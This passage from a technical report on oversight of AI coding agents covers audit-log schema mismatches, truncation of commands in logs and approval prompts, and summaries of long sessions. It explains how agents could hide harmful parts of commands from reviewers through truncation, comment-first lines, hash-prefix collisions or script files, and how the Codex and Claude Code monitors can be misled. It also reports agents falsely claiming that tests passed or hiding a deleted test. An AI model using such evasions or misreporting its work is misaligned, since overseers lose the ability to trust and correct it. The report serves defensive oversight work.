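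**Version differences.** Google's parser also shows how long a receiving system can take to support newer parts of the standard. It became the default for OCSF data in June 2023. It added support for the categories in OCSF version 1.1.0 in February 2025, for "Detection Finding", the class for security alerts, in September 2025, and for more of that class's fields in November 2025. OpenShell uses this class for some of its most serious events, such as signs that a sandbox's own credential has been compromised. As of February 2026, the parser's change log listed no OCSF version later than 1.1.0. OpenShell now emits only 1.8.0 and ignores its old setting for choosing another version, so a team that sends its records to Google Cloud should check which fields arrive.

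OpenShell's automatic drafter groups refusals using a key that leaves out the method and path. Forty refused attempts to update a notes file and one refused attempt to delete the repository would therefore go into the same entry. Even if the drafter has sample requests to work from, they might not include the deletion attempt.

Docker's *Inspect policy status and rules* describes a milder case. The default policy list shows only rule counts, such as "42 allow, 1 deny". The labels L4 and L7 appear only if the list includes an L7 rule. Someone who has filtered the list may therefore see only "42 allow", and has to know that a missing label means the rules apply to whole hosts. A wider view shows one row per rule.

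### An approval with no link to its request

Schemas can also lose the connection between two records that are each complete. Docker preserves this connection when a sandbox needs permission to reach a network address. It writes one record for the approval request and, if the user agrees, a second for the approval. Both have the same `approval_request_id`, so an investigator can match them. If the user dismisses the prompt, Docker writes no second record.

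Docker handles approvals differently for tools that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. Whether the user approves or declines, the record has no request ID and no field for the approval's scope. It includes a digest only if the user declines. The digest is a short code computed from the request's contents, and it shows that the request the user answered was the one Docker had held.

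This leaves the evidence weakest for the calls that went ahead. Docker leaves parameter values out of its records for privacy, so if an agent calls the same payment tool twice within a few seconds and the user approves one call, an investigator has to match the approval to a call by time, sandbox and tool name. That will often work, but it is a guess, and certainty matters most for these calls. Docker already has the ID for network approvals and could presumably add it for tool approvals.

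### The GitHub write in three formats

The table follows the refused PUT request from the first section. The error reply and the log line come from zredlined's run and the field lists in NVIDIA's documentation. The last column shows what OpenShell's automatic drafter would have proposed for the same refusal if it had no sample of the request. In the actual run, Codex wrote the proposal and kept the method and path.

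| Detail | Error reply to the agent | Shorthand log line | Drafted rule without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host and port | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calling program (curl) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Method (PUT) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Path (repository and file) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reason for the refusal | Yes, as the missing rule | Yes, in brief | No |
| Encrypted connection (https) | No | Wrong: recorded as http | No |
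| Text meant for the file | No | No | No |
| User's instruction | No | No | No |

The log line and the drafted rule each contain information that the other lacks. A reviewer with both could reconstruct most of the request, but a reviewer with only the drafted rule could not recover the path. The agent received the fullest of the three accounts.

In zredlined's May run, the agent's command used https, but the log line begins the address with `http://`. The only sign of encryption in that line is the port number, 443, so someone scanning for credentials sent unencrypted might have raised a false alarm. NVIDIA's current examples show https for the same kind of request, so the project seems to have fixed the error.

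For the same write, Docker can produce a record with the method, host, port, path, signed-in user and, if available, the agent. The record has no field for the calling program. It also leaves out the query string, the part of a web address after the question mark. Query strings often contain secrets, which is a good reason to omit them, but an agent can also use one to smuggle data out. A GET request that looks up a public page has the same path in Docker's record as one that appends a stolen key to that page's address.

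### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

OpenShell and Docker record the enforcement layer's side of an action. For the agent's side, many developers use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does as it runs. Its semantic conventions standardize field names so that tools from different companies can read one another's data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers operations such as starting an agent and running a tool. The messages sent to and from the model are optional because they are likely to contain personal data. The definitions of the available tools, which can be very long, are also optional.

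The web-agent company TinyFish points out that these conventions have fields for a tool's input and output, but none for whether a policy permitted the call or a person approved it. A company that wants to record that decision in its traces has to invent a field, and another company will probably invent a different one.

A trace may also fail to show which system refused a request. OpenShell returns the web error code 403 for a forbidden request, and GitHub returns the same code when an access token lacks permission. The convention's `error.type` field takes a short identifier, with `_OTHER` as the fallback when the software has no better identifier. If the agent's trace keeps only "403", a reader cannot tell whether the sandbox blocked the request or GitHub received and refused it.

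The field names are also still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), each release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed the conventions for AI. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system`, the field for the company behind the model, with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for only one name will miss data recorded under the other. Product documentation can also differ from the current convention. The log-analysis company Axiom's guide lists tool arguments as `gen_ai.tool.arguments`, while the convention uses `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`. A query using the convention's name would find no arguments in data that follows Axiom's list, and someone might conclude that the tool had received none.

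In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions into their own repository. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they were still marked "Development" and that the new repository had made no official release by 21 August. In June the repository's front page had only "TODO" where the schema's address should be, which OpenTelemetry normally uses to identify the version a record follows. The conventions are reasonable to adopt for debugging, where a wrong guess does little harm, but they are not ready to be the only record of who allowed what.

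### Repairs and what they cost

The most useful repair is to keep the original record, unconverted, somewhere that outlives the sandbox. Every mismatch described above becomes recoverable if someone can go back to the source and convert it again with a corrected parser. For OpenShell this means turning on full records and sending them to an outside collector, which adds to storage and traffic. Traces are the expensive part. NVIDIA estimates their volume as

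R × (1 + S)

entries per second, where R is the number of inspected requests per second and S is the average number of recorded stages within each. An agent fleet making 50 requests a second, with four stages each, would produce 250 entries a second. An operator who cannot afford that can leave traces off, because the log events do not depend on them.

A complete record is also more attractive to attackers. zredlined built a log lookup for agents, and a code review of it found that one route through the proxy wrote refused addresses to disk with their query strings, which could include access tokens. The developer then removed the query strings from the lines that agents can read but put off fixing the file itself. Whoever keeps the original record should restrict access to it and set a date for deleting it.

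When the formats must stay separate, a shared identifier can link their records. OpenShell gives every inspected web request an ID and includes it in the related events and in the response to the agent. The agent's software can save the ID in its own trace, which lets an investigator match the agent's record of the request to the enforcement layer's. The supervisor removes any ID the agent supplies, because an agent could otherwise label a harmful request with the ID of an approved one. OpenShell also stores trace identifiers from inside the sandbox as links marked untrusted.

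NVIDIA lists the ID's limits. Its guarantee does not cover connection-level traffic that the proxy does not inspect, and messages sent over a WebSocket after the opening handshake do not reuse the handshake's ID. The ID also does not prove that GitHub carried out the request. Because one request can produce several records, anyone counting requests has to group the records by ID first.

Software should reject unknown fields in a policy. The automated review of krishicks's proposal found two settings, one for malformed messages and one for batches, that the software accepted in a policy and then ignored, so an operator who used them would believe in a protection that did not exist. A log parser should instead store an unknown field under a general heading and alert someone, because if it rejected the field, the reviewer would lose the entire event. OCSF records have an `unmapped` section for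 this purpose, and OpenShell uses it for details such as the phase of an inspection. Other tools can't interpret those fields until someone writes a mapping.

Distinguishing "absent" from "false" requires little more than an extra permitted value. An early version of zredlined's log lookup could return an empty list of refusals either because there had been none or because full logging was off, as it is by default. The developer added a `log_available` field so that the agent could tell which, and later switched the lookup to the shorthand log, which is always on. krishicks's proposal writes `<empty>` where a call has no parameters, so that a blank can mean only a fault. If a caller disconnects before a change finishes, OpenShell records the change's status as "unknown" and notes that it may have taken effect, which is more useful to an investigator than an unverified "failed".

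In some fields, a blank tells an investigator nothing, regardless of the format. A caller can decide whether the gateway's events include a trace ID, so NVIDIA warns against treating a missing one as significant. The schema's documentation should list such fields, because an investigator who finds a blank in the middle of a suspicious session will be tempted to treat it as evidence.

Finally, somebody has to recheck the mappings whenever either side changes version, ideally by converting the same saved event before and after the upgrade and comparing the fields. Docker puts a schema version in every record and advises customers to tie their field mappings to it. Its two sample records, dated 25 September and 22 October 2026, have versions 1.216.0 and 1.228.0. Few teams will review their mappings by hand at that pace, so the parser should automatically flag any record whose version nobody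 has checked.

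## Cutting long records without hiding the part that matters

A record can pass through every format with its fields correctly named and still reach the reviewer with the end of a field missing. Most systems that store or display text cut whatever exceeds a maximum length, which is called truncation. Agents run into these limits more often than people do because they will write commands of several thousand characters that nobody would type by hand.

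### Where the limits are

The operating system can be the first place a record is cut. Linux's audit system records the programs that start, but its "process title" field holds only the first 128 bytes of the command line. In *128 Character limit on proctitle field?*, a thread on the Linux audit mailing list, someone was using that field to check container commands for options that a security standard prohibits or requires. Some of the commands had 23 or more parameters. Such a check misses a prohibited option past the limit and treats a required one there as absent. The limit is deliberate, because a single argument can be 128 KB long and a command can have almost any number of them. Another reply in the thread points out that a separate audit record, execve, holds the whole command line.

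The execve record also has a size limit, because the programs that read audit messages could accept only about 8,000 characters at a time. Paris's *break large execve argument logging into smaller messages* changed the kernel to split long arguments into numbered pieces instead of cutting them. This keeps all the text, but the reader has to reassemble it, and each piece is another record that a busy system can drop.

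Log collectors can also cut long records. Splunk, a widely used system for searching logs, has a limit of 10,000 characters per line, and a user called DanielAmlung found that Splunk's own audit logs exceeded it. Another user explained that when software assembles an event from several parts, the length can't be determined in advance. The connection between two systems can also limit line length. Red Hat's *Openshift 4.8 truncate audit logs when using ClusterLogForwarder and rsyslog target server* describes long lines losing text on their way from OpenShift, a platform for running containers, to a separate log server. An operator who checked only the sending side might never notice the loss.

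Some length limits come from the log format itself. Tenable, a security company, lists a limit of 4,000 characters for a custom text field in the Common Event Format, which many security products use to exchange logs.

Telemetry from the agent's own program tends to have tighter limits. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, Claude Code can export the arguments of each tool call, but it truncates any value over 512 characters. If the agent writes a 3,000-character script to a file, the exported copy contains about a sixth of it. Claude Code also exports the original size of the input in a separate field, so a reader who checks it can tell that most of the script is missing.

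CloudTrail is the Amazon Web Services log of actions in a customer's cloud account. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*, it shortens an error message over 1 KB but omits a request's parameters entirely if they exceed 100 KB. Customers who keep events in a searchable database can raise the maximum event size from 256 KB to 1 MB. CloudTrail then cuts a field only if the field exceeds its own limit and the whole event exceeds 1 MB, and it cuts the request parameters and error message last.

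The message that alerts a person can be too long for the service that delivers it. alexweav's *Emit warning-level logs when truncating messages in notifications* made Alertmanager, a program that sends alerts from monitoring systems, log a warning whenever it shortens a message. This helps whoever reads the log, but that may not be the person reading the alert on a phone.

| System and field | Limit | What happens to longer text |
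|---|---|---|
| Linux audit, program's short name | 16 characters | Linux cuts it |
| Linux audit, process title | 128 bytes | Linux cuts it |
| Linux audit, one execve argument | About 7,500 characters per record | Linux splits it into numbered records |
| Claude Code telemetry, one argument | 512 characters | Claude Code cuts it and exports the original size of the whole input |
| Claude Code telemetry, all arguments of one call | About 4,000 characters | The same |
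| Claude Code telemetry, the model's reply | 60 KB by default | Claude Code cuts it and exports the original length |
| Splunk, one line | 10,000 characters, adjustable | Splunk cuts it |
| CloudTrail, error message | 1 KB | CloudTrail cuts it |
| CloudTrail, request parameters | 100 KB | CloudTrail omits the field |

Whether a length limit counts bytes or characters matters when the text is not in English. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so a 128-byte limit holds only 42 of them.

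### What each kind of cut loses

Most software shortens text by keeping the start and dropping the end. This works for news articles, which begin with the main point, but the most important part of a shell command often comes last. The final argument of a copy command is usually the destination, and a chain of commands often begins with harmless setup. The command `find . -name '*.log'` only lists log files, but adding `-delete` to the end removes them. `curl` followed by an address downloads a script, and adding `| bash` runs it. Both examples are among the test cases in *agent*, where Cárdenas, Leal and dino wrote tests for the code editor Zed after finding that its approval dialog could hide such commands.

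Cutting off the end of an encoded message can make the rest useless. AWS encodes some of its explanations for refusing a request, and a user in *unable to decode cloud trail encoded authorization message* could not decode one. It ended in "...", and the user did not know whether it was incomplete. The reply attributed the failure to the 1 KB limit and recommended capturing the message when the call fails, before CloudTrail shortens it.

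Software that keeps the end instead will show the `-delete` but may cut the program's name, or the `sudo` that runs it with administrator rights. It may also cut the folder the command runs in. If a command begins with `cd /srv/production` and ends with `rm -rf cache`, a reader who sees only the end cannot distinguish this deletion from the same one on a test server.

Cutting the middle suits a command's output because it keeps the end, where the error or result often appears. Given 90 non-blank lines, the code in *ctx shell.rs* keeps the first 15 and the last 15, and replaces the other 60 with a note that they are missing and how to get them back. But in a chain of seven commands, the one that matters could easily be the fourth, and cutting the middle would remove it.

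An agent that is trying to hide something, or that is following instructions an attacker planted in a file, can also exploit any fixed rule by putting the harmful part where the software is known to cut. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix from 17 April that makes Claude Code's transcript show the full text of multi-line commands that begin with a comment. Before the fix, an agent could have put `# run the tests` on the first line and hidden a deletion on the second. Anthropic describes the fix as closing "a UI-spoofing vector", so it evidently thought an attacker could use the short display. Four days earlier, Anthropic had started shortening the display of very long single-line file writes, which had previously filled many screens. Few people would have read all those screens, but one changed value in such a file is now easier to miss.

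### Fitting 93 characters into 80

NVIDIA gives a 93-character sample of the reason OpenShell's proxy sends back when it refuses a connection. It begins with the refused program, Node.js, and the policy, and ends with the "ancestors", the programs that launched Node.js. The only ancestor here is Claude Code, at `/usr/local/bin/claude`. An OpenShell change from April 2026 described a limit of 80 characters, which would leave:

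`binary '/usr/bin/node' not allowed in policy 'allow_api' (ancestors: [/usr/local`

A reviewer can still see that the proxy refused Node.js but not which agent was responsible. If the machine had another agent at `/usr/local/bin/codex`, its refusals would look the same.

This is an illustration, not a recorded incident. The sample is an error reply, which the agent receives in full, but a person would more likely see the reason at the end of a log line. NVIDIA's current logging guide gives no length limit, so operators should check where their version cuts log lines.

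The software has to remove 13 characters, and the result depends on where it takes them from.

| Part removed | Missing text | What the reader no longer knows |
|---|---|---|
| End | `/bin/claude])` | Which agent launched the program |
| Start | `binary '/usr/` | The full path of the refused program, though `bin/node` remains |
| Middle, keeping 40 characters at each end | `licy 'allow_a` | The name of the policy |

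Removing the start does the least damage here, but only because of how the sentence happens to be worded. Rewording it works better:

`agent /usr/local/bin/claude: binary '/usr/bin/node' not in policy 'allow_api'`

This version has the same facts in 77 characters, so it doesn't need to be cut. If a longer policy name pushed it over the limit, the agent's name would still appear.

### Approvals that showed only part of a command

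Users of coding agents have reported several cases where the text on the screen was shorter than the command it represented. Each report comes from one user or a handful, so the reports show that the failure happens but not how often.

In *Approval only showing start of command*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user on a Mac reported that approval prompts seemed too simple for what the agent was doing. To check, the user had Codex request permission for a two-part command. The first part activated a Python environment, and the second, after `&&`, printed a sentence about having escalated permissions. The prompt showed only the first part. After the user approved it, both parts ran, and the window listing the finished command still omitted the second. The whole command would have fitted on one line, so its length doesn't explain the omission.

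OpenAI's support service, itself an AI agent, replied that this was a known limitation that users could not fix, and advised against approving any command that was not fully visible. That advice is hard to follow when the prompt doesn't show that part of the command is missing. The thread ends without a fix. The user's test is better evidence than the support agent's reply, because the output proved that the hidden part had run.

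Codex has also shortened its record of past decisions. A change from September 2025 moved the command from the approval box to the session's history. The change is preserved, with screenshots, in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex. After the user decided, the line recording the decision kept at most 80 characters of a long command, with an ellipsis. Someone who later relied on that line to check what the user had approved could miss the end of the command.

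The coding tool Cursor had a problem displaying its allowlist, the list of commands that its agent may run without asking. In *Allowlist visually truncates long commands*, a user of a version built on 6 August 2025 reported that the settings page showed `$env:FORCE_DETERMINISTIC_EXECUTION=1` as `$env:FORCE_DETERMINISTIC_`, despite plenty of empty space beside it. The page also clipped the bottom of the letter g, so "git" looked like "qit". The thread closed automatically with no fix.

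*Allowlist still visually truncates long commands* reported the problem again, in a version built on 27 March 2026. This time Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and said commands were cut off after roughly 25 to 30 characters. The user's example, a 46-character path to the testing program pytest, would have been cut off inside the name of the project folder, so it would have looked the same as an entry for any other program in that folder. Cursor had stored the full commands in an internal database, and staff suggested keeping the list in a text file instead.

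redstar, in *Cursor Settings window layout*, reported the same fault in a version built on 14 April 2026. Some months later, staff returned to that thread to announce that the list now used the full width of the window and wrapped long entries. The fix therefore came at least eight months after the version in the first report. A cut here can do more harm than one in a single prompt, because each entry on the list is a standing approval.

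In the most extreme case, the prompt did not show the command at all. In *Bug Report*, a user running a Cursor build dated 8 February 2026 described "Run" and "Skip" buttons beside an empty command field. Staff called it a known issue, with a few similar reports from different versions and platforms, and asked for details to help find the cause. The thread contains no fix.

Zed's fix for shortened commands was incomplete. Its dialog had shown only the first line of a command and a count of the rest, such as "3 more lines". Cárdenas and colleagues announced that terminal commands would now always appear in full. One of their tests uses a four-line command that ends by killing a process, and requires the last line to be visible. But the test examines the text passed to the display code, which then folds everything after the third line behind a button. A reviewer would see three harmless lines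 of that command and "1 more line". For other tools, the team kept showing only the first line and an ellipsis because they considered these tools less of a security concern. That may not be true of a tool that sends payments or deletes records.

### Putting the decisive fields first

The easiest remedy is to order a record so that whatever gets cut from the end is unimportant. The fields that distinguish minimal pairs go first, and free text such as the agent's rationale goes last. Someone has to choose the order for each kind of action and revise it when the actions change.

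A shell command can't be safely reordered, because the order is part of its meaning. The software can instead show a list above the command of every program in the chain, every file it writes to, and every address it contacts. This requires a parser that understands the shell's rules. The list should accompany the command rather than replace it, because an incomplete list could mislead a reviewer.

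### Marking what is missing

Every cut should leave a mark showing the number of characters removed. Kubernetes, a system for running containers, can add a label to a shortened audit event, but the label's value is always "true", so a reader cannot tell how much is missing.

A mark showing how much text was removed also takes up space. In the OpenShell example, "[13 characters removed]" is 23 characters long, so fitting it within the 80-character limit would mean removing 36 characters, including the entire list of ancestors. A shorter mark such as "[+18]" uses only five characters.

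More than one system may shorten a record. If one cuts a 3,000-character command to 512 and the next cuts that to 80, the second can count only the 432 characters it removed, although 2,920 are missing. The software that first records the action should therefore store the original length in a separate field, and each later system should use that length to calculate how much is missing. The screen should show the truncation mark outside the command's text, because an agent can type an ellipsis or a false count into a comment.

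### Linking to the full record

A link to the full record lets the reviewer read the text that was cut. Before cutting anything, the software stores the full text and computes a hash of it, like the digest in Docker's approval records. The screen shows the hash, and anyone who opens the full record can recompute it to confirm that the text matches what the enforcement layer received.

A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters, which would fill most of an 80-character line. The first 12 are enough to look up a record but not to prove a match. An agent that generated about 17 million variants of a harmless command and as many of a harmful one would probably find one of each whose hashes start with the same 12 characters, and a laptop can do that in under a minute. The screen can show the shortened hash as long as the software compares the full one.

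The other drawback is that the full text must be saved whenever a record is cut, which requires storage and access controls. NVIDIA makes OpenShell's complete event record optional, so by default a shortened log line has no full version to link to. *The 20k-40k character loss zone for the Shell tool* reports a subtler gap in a June 2026 version of Cursor's command-line tool, which cut the output of shell commands at 20,000 characters but saved the full text to a file only from 40,000. An output of 30,000 characters therefore lost its excess permanently. Using the same threshold for both would close the gap.

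### Withholding the approve button

For actions that are hard to undo, the prompt can keep the approve button inactive until the reviewer has seen the whole action. Zed's dialog instead lets long commands scroll so that the buttons stay in view. This is convenient, but it lets someone approve a command without seeing its last line.

The button also needs protection against a faulty display. The Codex prompt would have passed a simple scrolling test, since the reviewer had seen everything on the screen. The software should activate the button only if the text it has displayed matches the text it is about to run. That check would also have caught Cursor's empty field.

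Making reviewers scroll to the bottom of a long command takes up their time and does not prove that they read it. An operator could instead refuse any command too long for one screen and make the agent split it up, but reviewers would then face more prompts. The agent might also save a 400-line script to a file and ask permission to run `bash setup.sh`, which fits on one screen but shows almost nothing of what the script will do. The length rule therefore has to count the script's contents, and the software has to check that the file has not changed between the approval and the run.

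## Summarising a long session for a reviewer

A coding agent can take hundreds of steps to finish one task, and few reviewers would have time to read the full text of every step, even if they received it. In an extreme case in 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how a group of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on using AI models to analyse the material, and that its investigators still had doubts about the models' findings.

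Most reviewers of a long session get a summary of it. Whoever writes the summary chooses what to keep, whereas a length limit cuts text at a fixed place regardless of content. The summary reads as complete even when it isn't, and the writer can also add things that never happened. According to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints about agents, users can currently either rely on the agent's own report, which may be inaccurate, or go through the record of its steps themselves.

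### Who writes the summary, and from what

The agent needs the least extra computation to write the summary because the whole session is already in its context, although it would be reporting on its own conduct. A second model had no part in that conduct, but it has only the information in its input. A program that follows fixed rules can copy certain items and drop the rest, so it cannot invent anything, but it will miss any danger that nobody wrote a rule for.

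Fixed rules can greatly shorten a record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied coding agents' reports in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, using a public collection of 5,851 real sessions with 355,942 tool calls. A search for commands that are hard to undo, such as forced pushes and recursive deletions, matched 1,148 of those calls. That is about one for every five sessions, few enough for a person to read them all.

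A summary's sources matter as much as who writes it. A second model that reads only the agent's messages will repeat the agent's mistakes in new wording, which makes its summary look like an independent account. The log of tool calls is better evidence because the agent doesn't write it.

Linking each statement in the summary to its source lets the reviewer check it without reading the whole log. This works well for actions, since "I edited the configuration file" can link to the edit. "The bug is fixed" is harder to link because no single action corresponds to it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking this kind of claim to whatever verified it, such as a test run, and marking the claim if the log contains no verification step.

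### What agents leave out of their own reports

In the 5,115 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare the agent's final message with the log, the message referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions. They also gave a model only the final message and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. The model scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match.

These numbers sound worse than they are because the method matched each claim to at most one action. Even "I updated all twelve test files" would count as one action. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so such a report could cover no more than 7% of the session, however well it was worded. The study therefore shows that reports are very short, but not how often they omit details that would affect a reviewer's decision. An omission rate for the 1,148 hard-to-undo commands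 would be more useful to someone designing a review process.

The false claims are more troubling. One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a pull request when it had only inspected an automated build and read some files. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action in the log for 63. They had picked the claims to cover each kind of verdict a model had given, so 63 out of 99 is not an estimate of how often reports are false.

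Reports were also less faithful when the agent changed course. When an agent followed its stated plan, its report tended to list actions in the same order as the log. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. The comparison is coarse because it used only broad types of action, such as reading and writing. But it suggests a problem for anyone who approves a plan and later reads the report, because the report may look most like the plan when the agent abandoned it.

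*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the AI research organisation Transluce, looked for more serious cases in the same public collection. It used a model to judge whether agents had oversold their success, and found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. "Severe" meant blatant or having significant consequences, which helps to explain why the rate is so far below the share of unsupported claims in the hand-checked sample.

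In one of Zhang's examples, an agent had to convert a set of integration tests, failed to convert one, and deleted it. The agent mentioned the deletion in its reasoning. In its closing summary, it put a green tick beside "Integration Tests Converted" and listed 16 converted tests from the same file, but the passage Zhang quotes omits the deleted one. A reviewer who saw only that passage would have no reason to look for the missing test.

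A separate model may not prevent false statements. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) tested 28 models and scored completeness separately from faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports what the summary states. Models that reasoned step by step before writing left out less, but they were no more faithful and sometimes less so. One large Qwen model scored 95.3% on faithfulness, while its reasoning version scored 93.9%. The models summarised conversations, including customer service calls and screenplays, and newer models may do better on agent sessions. Still, an operator who switches to a reasoning model for its fuller summaries shouldn't assume they are also more accurate.

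Summaries can also make uncertain information sound settled. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) examined 15 failed runs in which an agent worked from a model's summary of its earlier steps, and found summaries that stated ambiguous information as fact. In the paper's larger experiments, agents that worked from summaries answered more readily but were right less often. These readers were agents, and 15 runs is a very small sample, but summaries could mislead a person in the same way.

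### Codex: a compact transcript and the exact request

The model reviewer in OpenAI's Codex gets a shortened version of the session but the complete request. This is sensible because a few missing characters can do the most damage in the request. The reviewer should not run into the problem that the Codex user on a Mac found, where the prompt showed only half of a command.

Because the transcript keeps relevant tool outputs, the reviewer can check where a name came from. If an agent asks to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can look for the earlier query that returned that name. But the transcript also exposes the reviewer to the agent's justifications and to any text an attacker has planted in a file or web page that the agent opened. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but do not say which part of the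 input was responsible.

In April 2026 the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning. It refused 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, which are attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads. It approved 99.1% of real requests.

OpenAI's Codex also gives the reviewer some facts it would otherwise have to infer. If a user overrides a refusal, Codex records an approval for one retry of that exact action and shows it to the reviewer, which can still refuse if the policy forbids the override. Codex also sends the main agent a message stating whether the reviewer refused or timed out, and that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe. Codex keeps transcripts of these reviews by default, so a person can later check what information the reviewer had.

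OpenAI has other monitors for its internal agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation), followed by human response. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it works. It doesn't depend on the agent's account of itself, but its score doesn't show what the agent did, so a person or another system still has to describe that for the reviewer.

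### Claude Code: the user's words and the agent's commands

Anthropic made nearly the opposite choice for auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a filter that removes the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to its tool calls, and all tool outputs. The classifier gets only the user's messages and the tool calls. Because the filter only deletes, the remaining text keeps its original wording.

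Anthropic removes the agent's prose from the classifier's input so that the classifier judges what the agent did rather than how the agent described it. Otherwise, the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by writing that an action is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that the agent definitely owns what it is about to delete.

The classifier's input leaves out tool outputs because hostile instructions usually enter a session through them. In Anthropic's example, an agent reads a file containing an instruction to post the project's secret settings to a web address for "validation", and then tries to do so. The classifier can judge this action without reading the file, because the user didn't ask the agent to send secrets to an outside address.

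Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs back, which made the classifier worse on a set of real cases where an agent had overstepped. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame its actions. Leaving out the user's messages along with the agent's messages and tool outputs produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons.

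Blackwell's theorem does not rule this out, because the classifier is not an ideal reader.

| Part of the session | Codex reviewer | Claude Code classifier, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's visible messages | Yes | No |
| Tool calls | Relevant ones | Yes |
| Tool outputs | Relevant ones | No |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

Anthropic admits that, because of its filter, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found a job name the user never mentioned in a query or made it up. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent lists the jobs on a cluster, then tries to cancel abc123. The list might show that abc123 is the user's only job, or it might show a dozen jobs, of which the agent picked the one with the most similar name. Both sessions look the same to the classifier once the filter has removed the list.

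Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier blocks an action when the agent chose the target itself, so it blocks the harmless cancellation as well as the risky one. Trusted software could distinguish the two by looking up the job's owner and supplying it in a separate field. Anthropic later did something similar with repository context.

Keeping the tool calls also lets the classifier see the text of a script the agent wrote, because that text is in the call that created the file. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge that text rather than the short command that runs the script. This helps with the problem of `bash setup.sh`, but not if the script was already in the repository. In that case, its text could have entered the session only as a tool output, which the filter removes.

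The user's words can also be lost when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so a classifier monitoring only that agent would treat everything in them as authorised by the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the user's messages are still available to compare it against. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews that agent's full history of actions and adds a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

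### What the March 2026 figures show

Anthropic tested the system on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, or about 40.

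Anthropic's account of individual misses is more informative than the 17%, which does not measure how much the classifier lost without the removed text. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. One user had said "Clean up the PR", and the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which can overwrite a branch's history. Both the user's words and the command were in its input. These misses therefore resemble the error of the reviewer who was shown the danger and misjudged it. Missing information could have caused some of the other misses.

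The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, told to lean towards blocking, missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls. Anything it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. Together, the two stages missed 17% of the overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls. Both stages read the same transcript, so the extra misses came from how the classifier weighed the evidence.

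However, Anthropic collected the 52 test actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. A harmful action that nobody noticed, perhaps because the record hid it, could not have entered the set. The test is therefore least able to detect the misses that information loss would cause.

OpenAI's 90.3% detection rate may be higher than Anthropic's 83% for reasons other than Codex's fuller transcript. OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones, and the two systems have different models and policies. A fair test would give one model the same cases with each kind of input.

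### Faster review and false confidence

Human reviewers have different limits from model reviewers, and a clearer summary can affect their confidence more than their accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

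In the first study, participants used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries in between. They found it long and repetitive and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

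The second study compared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between the three, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had seemed reasonable.

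For the final study, the researchers combined the specification and the full record of steps in one display. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked it to the relevant step and screenshot. Every participant judged four answers with this display and four with the original one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
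|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Average time when the participant caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when the participant missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

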